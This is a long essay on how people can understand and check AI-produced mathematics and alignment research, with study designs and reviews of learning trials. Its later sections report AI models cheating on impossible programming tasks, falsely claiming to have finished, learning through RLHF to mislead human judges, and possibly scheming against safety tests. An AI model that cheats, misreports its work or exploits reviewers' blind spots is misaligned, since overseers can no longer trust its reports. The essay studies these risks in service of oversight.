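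Nobody had to read the proof to find out whether it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Several independently written programs then checked every step, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. The communities declared full confidence in the result and looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

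Reports conflict on how long a version of the proof in ordinary language would be. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said his draft ran to over 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. Three days later, Alpöge called that number a joke, and Landymore now puts the length at 60,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities give the length of the code but no page count. Reading 60,000 pages at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years. But Alpöge also said he expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary, so the proof's central idea may be far shorter than either figure suggests.

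Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody can say why, even though the reason is in a file that anyone can download. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as telling The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

They have started looking, though. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Two weeks is a very short time, so nobody can yet say whether the proof will remain unexplained or mathematicians just need longer to explain it.

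### From refutation to simpler proof in days

Another famous result of the autumn was much easier to absorb. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition names three answers to these choices and requires at least one of them. The task is to find out whether some set of choices meets every condition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps. If *c* were 0.1, ten more choices would double the work.

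In late October 2026 OpenAI published an AI's proof that the hypothesis is false. The AI had found a method whose number of steps grows roughly like

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

apart from constants and a smaller factor. The fraction after *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* that somebody might propose. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, it reaches one half only when *n* has 78 digits. The method therefore won't speed up anyone's computer, but it overturns an assumption on which many other results depend.

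By the Wednesday of the same week, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow praised them for aiming at simplicity instead of the best possible bound, and recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. Within days, Bernardo Subercaseaux had also applied the idea to a new case. Fortnow reported his observation that the new method gives ordinary computers a faster way to simulate a theoretical kind of machine that makes lucky guesses.

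Understanding then spread more widely. Less than four weeks later, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for his readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). A still simpler refutation existed by the end of November, and the consultant John Cook described it in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). In the same month, Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had worked through and understood an AI's proof of a long-open conjecture in quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed.

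The refutation had several advantages over the Riemann proof. OpenAI released a paper along with the Lean code, and specialists could read and rewrite the paper in a few days. The argument also seems to have needed no unfamiliar tools, since mathematicians call a proof elementary when it avoids advanced methods. Both computer scientists were willing to spend time on a result that somebody else had already announced. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and a colleague to study the proof, and having proposed the hypothesis, Impagliazzo and Paturi were best placed to explain why it failed.

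O'Donnell and Kintali's work is an example of digestion, in which experts turn a correct but opaque result into one that people understand. They probably learned more from writing their versions than most people will from reading them, as MIRI's researchers did when they wrote their paper on logical induction.

Few results will get this much attention. Three weeks before the refutation, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night that claimed to solve 372 major open problems. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that they would take a while to process. He had Claude build a web page to help people navigate the ones in his field, but someone still has to choose a manuscript and work through it, and only a limited number of people can do that.

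### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao had warned of this in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which he finished in August, three months before the Riemann proof appeared. He wrote that a computer might soon verify a proof of a major theorem while nobody understood the argument well enough to explain it.

According to Tao, mathematicians who wanted only as many solutions as possible would get a lot of wrong ones, so they also want the solutions verified. But a verified proof may be unreadable, so they want a clear account as well. Even a readable proof does little for the subject until other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks with, as Tao puts it, "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

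For most of history, mathematicians could judge their progress by the first stage alone. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, teach it to students and explain it to colleagues, so the other goals were met along the way. Tao thinks AI breaks this connection. It can produce proofs far faster than people can check, read or absorb them, and he calls the result "proof indigestion". A website for problems posed by Paul Erdős already had dozens of AI-written proofs, many of them probably correct. A substantial number had no expert to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them admitted they weren't qualified to do so.

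His remedy is to give people less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking results. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that nobody should publish a result if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By this rule, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

Tao's remarks about style apply to anyone who reads an AI's analysis. He finds that AI-written proofs often spend pages on trivial steps and rush through the new part, or even obscure it. This may well improve. In a test in the spring, experts judged AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems on both correctness and exposition, and they passed at least one solution for seven of the problems. But Tao thinks better writing could cause another problem. A person's proof usually contains signs of where the author struggled, such as an unusually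 careful lemma, an apology or a change of notation, and these show readers where to slow down. A polished text may be "easy to read and hard to learn from" if it makes the hard steps look as smooth as the easy ones.

Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was younger. By fighting through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out. Tao is an exceptionally gifted reader, and others presumably gave up. Still, his experience agrees with the trial in which programmers who had to fix their own errors did better on the quiz. Tao also goes further than the research on fluency by suggesting that readers of a polished text may actually understand less, because they don't know where the difficulty was.

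An AI could mark the hard steps if asked. Tao would also like authors to describe their false starts, but he finds current AI tools opaque about how they solve problems. An account of false starts that an AI made up afterwards would be worse than no account.

Tao does this kind of work himself. In July he posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, which *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) lists among its references. A mathematician can check a counterexample of this kind by calculation, but needs much longer to work out why one exists and how someone might have thought of it.

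### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could then share those ideas and build on them. A proof also freed people from having to trust anyone, since each reader could in principle go through the argument alone. Most mathematicians regard a fully formal proof, with every step spelled out, as the ideal that ordinary proofs approximate. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal. In their view, a proof should be something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and by that standard the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof.

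They are right that the 17 million lines don't do what a proof normally does for a reader. Someone who accepts the theorem today has a very good reason, but that reason is trust in the software and the people who ran it, much like the boy's trust in his father.

One reply is that people can know that a result is true before they understand why. This happened with the four-colour theorem, and again in October, when Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the refutation but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". The simpler proofs were already available for anyone who wanted them. The Lean and Mathlib communities take the same attitude to the Riemann hypothesis, certifying the proof and leaving the explanation for later.

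This reply seems right about the word "empty". Mathematicians now know something they had wanted to know since 1859. Anyone looking for the reason also knows that one exists, which was never certain before. Whether somebody explains the code matters more than whether we call it a proof or, as Tao does, an incomplete one.

The reply is weaker if it suggests that understanding will follow by itself. O'Donnell and Kintali took on a famous result that they could simplify quickly, but someone who spends three years extracting the idea from 17 million lines of code may end up with no new theorem. If the credit goes to whoever announces a result first, few people will have a reason to find out why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that truth can come first and still agree with Tao that mathematicians should reserve some of the credit for the later work of understanding it.

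### Digestion without a proof checker

Suppose a researcher wants to digest an AI's six-page analysis of what it takes to reason about the real world. Like O'Donnell, she could write a shorter version with only the essentials. If she then applies her version to a chess program and gets the wrong answer, she can't tell whether she left out something important or found a mistake in the analysis. If O'Donnell had found a gap in his proof, he would have known the fault was in his own version, because a computer had checked the original theorem.

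It may be worse if her version works on every example she tries. In mathematics, other people can check a simplified proof line by line, but here each person who retells the analysis may gloss over a difficulty that nobody had solved. The version that everyone understands may then be easier to follow than the original but contain the same mistakes.

Chess and Go players also had an outside way to check their understanding. A grandmaster could find out whether a move was good by consulting AlphaZero or by playing on, and Go players learned from wins and losses in thousands of games. Conceptual researchers have no similar stream of results they could use to discover that they have misunderstood.

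Even in mathematics, people had to do some of the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities first required that the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib be correct, and experts in Lean and number theory had to vet it. They could do so because mathematicians had long agreed on what the zeta function is. There is no agreed definition of "agency", and finding one is often the purpose of the research, so a proof checker can't be used until researchers have done that work.

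Tao's rule about giving a talk still applies, and it takes little effort to follow. Before a team adopts an AI's definition of deception, one member could explain it to colleagues without the text and answer their objections. The grandmasters' puzzles suggest that a team could also give people worked cases and let them find the distinction themselves. AlphaZero supplied the right answers in chess, but in conceptual work people could use only cases they already agree on.

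Readers will often also lack the familiar methods that helped with the refutation. Specialists already knew what a SAT algorithm was, so they had to learn only one new idea. With an analysis that tries to replace muddled concepts, readers may have to give up the terms they would normally use to explain it to one another. The grandmasters found it hard to abandon their old principles even after seeing better moves, and they lost points as a result. A researcher who resists an AI's new concept may also be holding on to a confusion, but may instead be the only person who has noticed that the concept is wrong.

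Mathematicians can let machine-checked proofs pile up until somebody has time to explain them, because the proofs have already been verified. A conceptual analysis that nobody has digested is much less useful, because the people who would explain it would also have to find out whether it is right.

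## How can transfer be tested and improved?

A brief search in December 2026 found no published study of whether reading a conceptual analysis, by an AI or a person, makes alignment researchers less confused. The learning trials covered topics that have textbook answers, and nobody compared the computer scientists who simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with readers of a different text.

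*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) comes closest to proposing a test of transfer. It recommends that independent auditors question the teams responsible for AI-run research. An auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and the team would have to explain it without AI, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody on the team understood a key aspect, any work that depended on it would stop until somebody did. This would catch cases where each researcher assumes that a colleague has understood an unclear step.

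But the audit would be least demanding about explaining why a model behaves as it does, which is where concepts matter most. The team must thoroughly understand the design of its work and know the findings well, while its explanations of the model's behavior only have to be as good as the rest of the industry's. A team could therefore pass while using the same muddled concept of deception as everyone else.

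*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the related problem of how accurately people can judge the answers of a model that knows more than they do. Its questions include whether judges do better if they can query the model, and whether they can pick up on surface features such as tone and confidence. A judge who learned to pick up on those features would be more accurate without understanding the subject any better.

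### Tests and how to cheat at them

To see what a test of transfer would involve, return to the AI's six pages on reasoning about the real world. Suppose they define it like this: a system reasons about the real world if its picture of the world includes the system itself. A hunter knows that the bear he is tracking may be tracking him. A chess program has no picture of the computer it runs on. (This definition is only an illustration, and it has a hole in it, which will be useful.)

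One test is to ask readers to classify systems that the text doesn't mention, including some where the definition and first impressions disagree. By the definition, a weather model doesn't reason about the real world, because its simulation leaves out the computer that runs it. Many people would say it does, because it simulates the actual atmosphere in great detail. Easy cases would show much less, since most people would put a farmer on one side and a pocket calculator on the other without reading the text. Readers should also give their reasons, because Ben gave two right answers about infinity for a bad reason. It also helps to give the same cases to people who haven't read the text.

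Experimenters can also plant errors in the analysis, such as a claim that the chess program would start to reason about the real world on a faster computer. Someone who has grasped the definition will object that speed doesn't add anything to the program's model of the world. But a reader might also catch the error because it contradicts page two, because its style is slightly off, or because they object to nearly everything. To rule out these explanations, the errors have to match the surrounding prose, and readers have to say what is wrong with each one.

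Producing a counterexample is harder, and it goes beyond the abilities on Hills's list. A laptop's power manager tracks the remaining charge and puts the laptop to sleep before the battery runs out. In a sense it has a picture of itself, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons about the real world. A reader who comes up with this case has found the flaw in the definition, unless they only remember the case from a forum thread. Experimenters can therefore follow up by asking the reader to repair the definition so that it excludes the power manager and keeps the hunter. The test works only if the experimenters know that the definition is flawed, since a sound definition has no counterexamples and a failure to find one would mean nothing.

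Asking readers to explain the idea without its key term, here "picture of the world", helps catch those who can repeat the term but don't understand it. However, a fluent writer can substitute a synonym such as "internal representation of its environment", and a grader may not notice that nothing has been explained. A better test is to give the explanation to somebody who hasn't read the analysis and see whether it helps them classify the weather model.

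All of these tests need repeating after a week or more, to see whether the understanding lasts. The second round needs new cases, because people can remember their verdicts on the old ones. They might also reread the text in between, so it is better not to announce the second test. Researchers who have used the concept at work in the meantime may do well for that reason, which makes it harder to tell how much the text helped.

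Before each round, readers can predict how well they will do. Comparing their predictions with their results shows how much they overestimate or underestimate their understanding.

### Twenty claims, ten of them wrong

Suppose an experimenter randomly divides alignment researchers into three groups. One group reads an AI's analysis of a confusing topic, another reads a human expert's analysis, and the third reads the papers and discussions that both analyses draw on. After 40 minutes, the experimenter takes the texts away and asks each person to judge 20 claims about cases that none of the texts covered. Ten claims are sound, and ten contain a planted error.

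Flagging a flawed claim is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. Here are three imaginary readers:

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Right answers | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 0.6 |
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 0.1 |
| Trusting | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 0.1 |

The suspicious reader found as many errors as the careful one, but only by objecting to three-quarters of all the claims. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of errors found removes the advantage of objecting so often. Someone who tossed a coin for each claim would average zero on this measure. They would get at least 11 answers right about 41% of the time, but at least 16 right less than 1% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that the careful reader understood something, and almost no evidence that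 the other two did.

The suspicious reader flagged 15 claims and the trusting reader flagged one, but both got the same score. The experimenter should also report the number of flags, because an AI's smooth prose might make people more trusting without changing how much they understand.

Psychologists often use a measure called *d′* for this kind of task:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

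The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The careful reader scores 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and the suspicious one scores 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. The trusting reader has no score without an adjustment, because *z*(0) is negative infinity. With only ten claims of each kind, scores will often be undefined in this way, so the plain difference is more practical.

The hard part is finding people who know which claims are flawed. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty in testing ways to supervise AI, and suggests using tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. The experimenter could likewise choose a confusion that only a few specialists in the field have cleared up, and keep only the claims on which those specialists agree. This would limit the experiment to questions that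 somebody has already answered.

The experiment would need several analyses of each kind, on several topics, to support conclusions about AI writing in general. With only one of each, it would show only which of two documents teaches better, and the AI's might lose because it happened to be a poor one. Readers shouldn't know who wrote each analysis, in case that affects how carefully they read.

### How many researchers would it take?

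Suppose readers of the human analysis average 0.45 on the difference measure, and readers of the AI's analysis average 0.35. The first group then catches one more error in ten. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.25, the effect is 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 standard deviations, close to several of the effects in the trials with students and online workers.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as 16 divided by the square of the effect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², about 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

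Effect of 0.4: 16 / 0.4² = 100 people per group

Effect of 0.74: 16 / 0.74² ≈ 30 people per group

A study with three groups would need 300 people to detect the smaller effect, and would still need about 90 to detect the larger one, which is the gap Shen and Tamkin found among programmers.

Samples this large are routine in experiments with students, but not in experiments with alignment specialists. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 experienced researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for their comparison with AI agents. If those 28 people were split into three groups of about nine, a study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or larger, which here means catching more than three extra errors in ten. A study that small would probably exaggerate any difference it found, because only an unusually large gap would stand out from the noise.

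Each researcher could instead read all three kinds of text, each on a different topic, with the pairings rotated from person to person. This removes differences between strong and weak readers from the comparison. If people's scores on two topics have a correlation of 0.5, comparing two kinds of text at an effect of 0.4 takes about 16 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.4² = 50 people in total, instead of 200. But the experimenter needs three suitable topics, and nobody who has seen the answers can take the test, including the specialists who write the claims. Philosophy or computer science students would be easier to find, but their results might not apply to people who have worked on agency for years.

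### Trying the problem first

Researchers can change how they read without waiting for that experiment. Before opening the AI's analysis, a researcher could spend twenty minutes writing down what she thinks it takes to reason about the real world and where her answer breaks down. She might then feel the confusion first, which many of MIRI's readers apparently never did.

Making people wait before they can use the AI may do little good by itself. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the textbook, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 25-question test without the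 book or the tutor and earned 25 cents for each right answer.

In Fischer and colleagues' study, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the book. The researchers had expected students who read before using the tutor to do best, but that group scored only 0.13 higher than the book-only group, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two tutor groups is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time.

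The students with free access still read the book, for nearly six minutes on average before their first question, and asked more as they went along. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think these students had been saving up problems that the others resolved on the spot. The students who waited were also somewhat overconfident, since their estimates of their own scores rose as much as the other group's but their actual scores rose less.

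The students spent those ten minutes reading, though, and had no problem to attempt, so the result is stronger evidence against a fixed waiting period than against trying first. *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) comes closer to testing whether trying first helps. Over ten weeks, 1,176 first-year science students in 48 course sections at four universities wrote three short scientific arguments and revised each after getting feedback. Ates randomly assigned whole sections to one of four kinds of feedback. In week 10, students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without AI.

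| Source of feedback | Improvement from draft to revision | Unaided score in week 10 (from 4 to 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Two fellow students | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Own assessment, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Own assessment, two fellow students, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

AI comments improved drafts more than peer comments did, but that advantage had disappeared by the time students worked alone. Students who had judged their own drafts before seeing the AI's comments scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on the unaided test than those who had gone straight to the AI. For students who also got peer comments and explained which suggestions they had accepted, the advantage was 0.48.

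The task is more relevant to conceptual research than fractions are, because graders looked at whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether the student had considered other explanations. However, students who assessed their own drafts also did more work, and Ates acknowledges that the extra time and effort could explain some of the benefit. To test whether the order matters, a trial would need another group to do the same self-assessment after seeing the AI's comments.

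### Recalling and explaining

Closing a text and trying to recall it usually works better than rereading it, though it feels worse. A clear analysis is easier to read the second time, and readers may mistake that ease for progress. In experiments that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students who had practised recalling a passage remembered more of it a week later than students who had reread it, even though rereading had made students more confident.

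Those students had to remember prose, and Ben could have remembered Cantor's definition perfectly. It makes more sense to practise recalling a concept by using it. A few days after reading the AI's six pages, the researcher could try to rebuild the definition and apply it to the system she is working on before checking the text.

When people explain the idea to a colleague instead of just recalling it, the colleague can ask about the power manager. Explaining also makes people aware of gaps in their understanding, as it did with zips, but how much they learn presumably depends on whether they then go back to the text, argue about it or give up.

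*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes practice exams for a large introductory biology course in which students had to explain each answer and state how confident they were. An AI then responded to the explanation and pointed them to pages in the textbook. About 40% of the students looked up the pages. Students also said they carried the habits from these practice exams into their real exams, but self-reports are weak evidence of that.

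### Letting the AI ask the questions

A chatbot that gives hints, like the better one in the Turkish trial, still leads people towards a solution it already has. Another approach is for people to produce something themselves and have the AI examine it. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 968 people who practised comforting someone in trouble. Each had three short text conversations with an AI that played someone who had just lost a job, for example. After each of the first two, some participants got comments from an AI coach on what they had written. Others watched two short videos of a human coach, did both, or got no feedback.

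An AI judge scored the conversations on six behaviours, such as asking the other person to say more and not giving unsolicited advice. Compared with people who got no feedback, those who watched the videos improved by 0.55 standard deviations, those with the AI coach by 0.98, and those with both by 1.26. The coach took no part in the conversations, so people applied its advice unaided, though only minutes after getting it. Improvement varied considerably between people, and only 22% of those with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without feedback.

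People's ratings of their own performance were almost unrelated to how well they did. After their conversations, 87% reported having shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person's feelings, but the judge agreed in only 9% of cases. An outside examiner can therefore tell people things about their performance that they would not have noticed themselves.

The coach taught the same six behaviours that the judge scored, so the gains are less impressive than they look. Kumar and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that 150 human raters ranked conversations much as the AI judge did. But in about a quarter of conversations, coached participants reused at least one three-word phrase from the coach's examples, such as "it sounds like". Saying the right thing is a large part of comforting a friend, whereas in conceptual research people may be able to say the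 right thing without understanding it.

An examiner who only asks questions is also easy to ignore. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a semester-long study of 329 students on a design and programming course. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI commented on every draft. It told some students what to change, for example by suggesting a more plausible wrong answer. It asked others only questions, such as whether all the wrong answers belonged to the same category. A third group got a mixture.

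Students revised 21% of their drafts after instructions, 12% after questions and 27% after a mixture of the two. The difference between instructions and the mixture could be due to chance, but questions alone clearly led to fewer revisions. The finished materials were about equally good in all three groups, and students were equally confident in them. Alsaiari and colleagues did not test what students could later do unaided, though Fan counts the trial as evidence that the type of AI help affects this. Students who read a question, thought about it and changed nothing may have learned more than those who followed an instruction.

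A larger follow-up, *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), compared ways of fitting the feedback into students' work. When AI help was optional, students opened it for only 1% of the materials they drafted. When the task included choosing among the AI's suggestions, they made about 0.6 more revisions per draft. A research team that wants its members to test themselves should probably schedule the tests.

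An AI examiner has a further weakness in conceptual research. Kumar and colleagues' coach could rely on an established account of what makes people feel heard, but there is no such account of agency. If the examiner makes the same mistake as the AI that wrote the analysis, it will approve when the reader repeats it. Asking the AI for awkward cases is safer than asking it to grade the reader. It might well suggest the power manager, and the researcher and her colleagues could then decide what the case shows.

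### Making the text easier to absorb

Writers can also reduce the work readers have to do. In their 2017 essay *Research Debt*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter describe the extra work that builds up when researchers publish ideas without making them easy to learn. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for the later work that quick fixes create. Research debt comes from poor explanations, half-digested ideas, bad notation and the large number of papers, and every newcomer has to work through it again.

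A good explanation can save a field time because one person writes it and many people read it. If someone spends 50 hours on an explanation that saves 200 readers two hours each, the field gains a net 350 hours, but the writer usually gets little credit. Olah and Carter wanted this kind of work, which they called distillation, to become a respected career, much as Tao now wants mathematicians to reward digestion.

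AI removes most of the effort of writing an explanation, and can even tailor one to a single reader, with examples from her own work. Whether she gains depends on what kind of effort it saves her. An AI should fix bad notation, because struggling with it teaches her nothing about agency. But she comes to understand the definition by working out whether the weather model counts as an agent, so an explanation that settles every case in advance may teach her less than one that leaves some open.

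Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, propose using AI to reduce how much people have to read. If AI agents had produced 200 papers, for example, another agent would condense them into five new documents. A separate AI would then try to predict the 200 papers' conclusions from those five documents alone. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the five documents would score, and developers could train AI systems to raise that score. People would have five documents to check instead of 200, and a better chance of keeping up with the research.

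This score measures transfer to an AI reader, which can easily follow dense abbreviations and unexplained terms and may already know much of the background. Training for the score would reward documents that help such a reader, even if people found them unreadable. A bare list of 200 conclusions would score well, although someone who memorised it would be in Ben's position. If some of the papers were wrong, the best-scoring documents would reproduce their errors.

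The scheme could include human readers with little change. Its designers could leave some papers' conclusions out of the five documents, then ask a few researchers to read the documents, predict those conclusions and give reasons. This would test the readers on new cases. There would never be enough researchers to score every version, but repeated small samples could show whether documents that score better with an AI also work better for people. If they do, the AI's score could replace many experiments that the field is too small to run.

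## Why is a conceptual result harder to check than an empirical one?

A researcher can fully understand an analysis and still be misled by it if the analysis is wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists understood the luminiferous aether, a medium they thought carried light much as air carries sound. They could explain it, apply it to new problems and correct their students' mistakes about it, but it doesn't exist. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether to show how badly an entire field can misjudge an idea. Physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity.

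An AI's analysis of agency could contain a mistake as serious as the belief in the aether, and we know of no experiment that would reveal it. People who read the analysis could still get full marks on a test of understanding if whoever wrote the answers had made the same mistake.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its quality. In the easiest domains, they can measure it. The developers of a language model measure how well it predicts internet text, and if a change to the training improves that measurement, the change worked. Alignment researchers have similar measurements, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a test. A developer can train an AI directly on such a score and see whether the score improves.

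Most science requires judgement. Biologists, for example, have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the results and what to try next, and no single number answers these questions. Still, an interpretation usually predicts something that another experiment can test, and other people can check any mathematics it relies on. Carlsmith thinks these two checks help explain why the sciences have made so much progress and reached so much agreement among experts. Fields without them seem weaker to him. Neuroscientists can do only so much to a living brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle disputes over theories that predict nothing testable.

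He puts much of alignment research in the same class as biology and physics, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it, partly because people have a good record of judging this sort of work. Companies that want AI to cure cancer or write software also have to check what it produces, so they will spend heavily on ways of doing so, and alignment researchers can use the results. (He adds that this help could come too late, if AI systems start rapidly improving AI before anyone has automated the other sciences.)

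Conceptual research lacks both checks, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, believes that philosophy and ethics have made progress this way. But disagreements in these subjects are far more widespread and persistent than in the sciences, and he doesn't want to rely on people's ability to judge such work. Alignment researchers even disagree about which existing work in their field is good, so it isn't clear what an AI would have to write to match the best human experts.

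AI may still be good at conceptual research. In April 2025 Carlsmith already rated the best models above most smart undergraduates at philosophy, and he notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for an experiment to finish. But he worries that people won't be able to tell the good work from the bad.

### When an AI's own report is wrong

Measurements are especially useful when an AI gives a misleading account of its own work, and Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already oversell work they haven't finished. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on alignment failures and tested the agents' methods on a benchmark they had held back, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own account. A conceptual analysis offers no separate method to test in this way, because the write-up is the whole product.

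AI systems also make false reports when a task has no solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite two companies' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The testers could recognise this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Defining what it takes to reason about the real world may also be impossible, if Soares is right that the question is confused. An AI could still give a confident six-page answer with no substance, and no tester would be in a position to recognise it.

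### The judgement inside an experiment

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that empirical alignment research is as easy to check as Carlsmith hopes. They imagine a developer that uses AI agents to study whether its next, more capable system is safe to release. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be both convincing and badly wrong, even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

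A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success. A fuzzy task has no clear standard, though people may still be good at it. For example, almost anyone can spot a bus in a photograph, but few people could define exactly what one looks like. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, and a safety estimate depends on several tasks of this kind.

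Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens, so they measure something else, such as its answers to an honesty test, and then have to judge how much the result reveals about what matters. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that depend on one another in ways that are hard to trace.

If people's judgement on conceptual questions is flawed, an AI trained on that judgement will learn the flaws, and reviewers will tend to miss the resulting mistakes because they share the same flaws. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in alignment a developer might discover one only after releasing a dangerous system.

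This argument weakens the case for optimism about empirical work without overturning it. Anyone can rerun a test of whether a model admits to having broken a rule and compare the scores. But rerunning the test won't settle whether a high-scoring model would also be honest about something it had strong reasons to hide. That depends on what honesty is and on how behaviour carries over to new situations. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case always involves some conceptual work, since somebody has to combine diverse evidence into one assessment of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without first needing major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think judgements about the relevance of ordinary experiments are already too unreliable to count on.

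### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make errors of judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to find. The best supported reason is that developers often reward a model when people approve of its answers. This trains the model to avoid mistakes that people notice but not the ones they miss, so the mistakes that remain are those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

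Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge answers a model produced before and after training on human feedback. The training made the answers no more correct, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and about 18 on programming tasks. The models are now far out of date and the judges were in a hurry, so the figures don't show how often a careful expert would accept a current model's mistakes. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where a convincing mistake earns no reward. They can't do this for conceptual research, so they are more likely to rely on human approval there.

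AI systems may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human reviewer who would never do this may not think to look for it. Other clues could be subtler, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from features that people overlook.

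More research also means more mistakes in total, and reviewers with a long queue have less time for each paper. If AI agents start designing the measures that other agents use to improve their work, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

Eventually an AI's argument may use concepts that people can't follow at all, but a reader who is lost usually knows it and can refuse to rely on the argument. A mistake in a passage that reads well is more dangerous to deconfusion, because the reader accepts it as part of what she now understands.

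### Ten papers and one assumption

AI-written papers are also more likely to share errors, because the same model may have written all of them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new system isn't scheming. The strength of the combined evidence depends heavily on whether the papers are independent.

Suppose a reader begins with even odds, 1 to 1, that the system is safe, and that each paper on its own would double the odds of safety. If the papers are independent, the doublings multiply:

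2¹⁰ = 1,024

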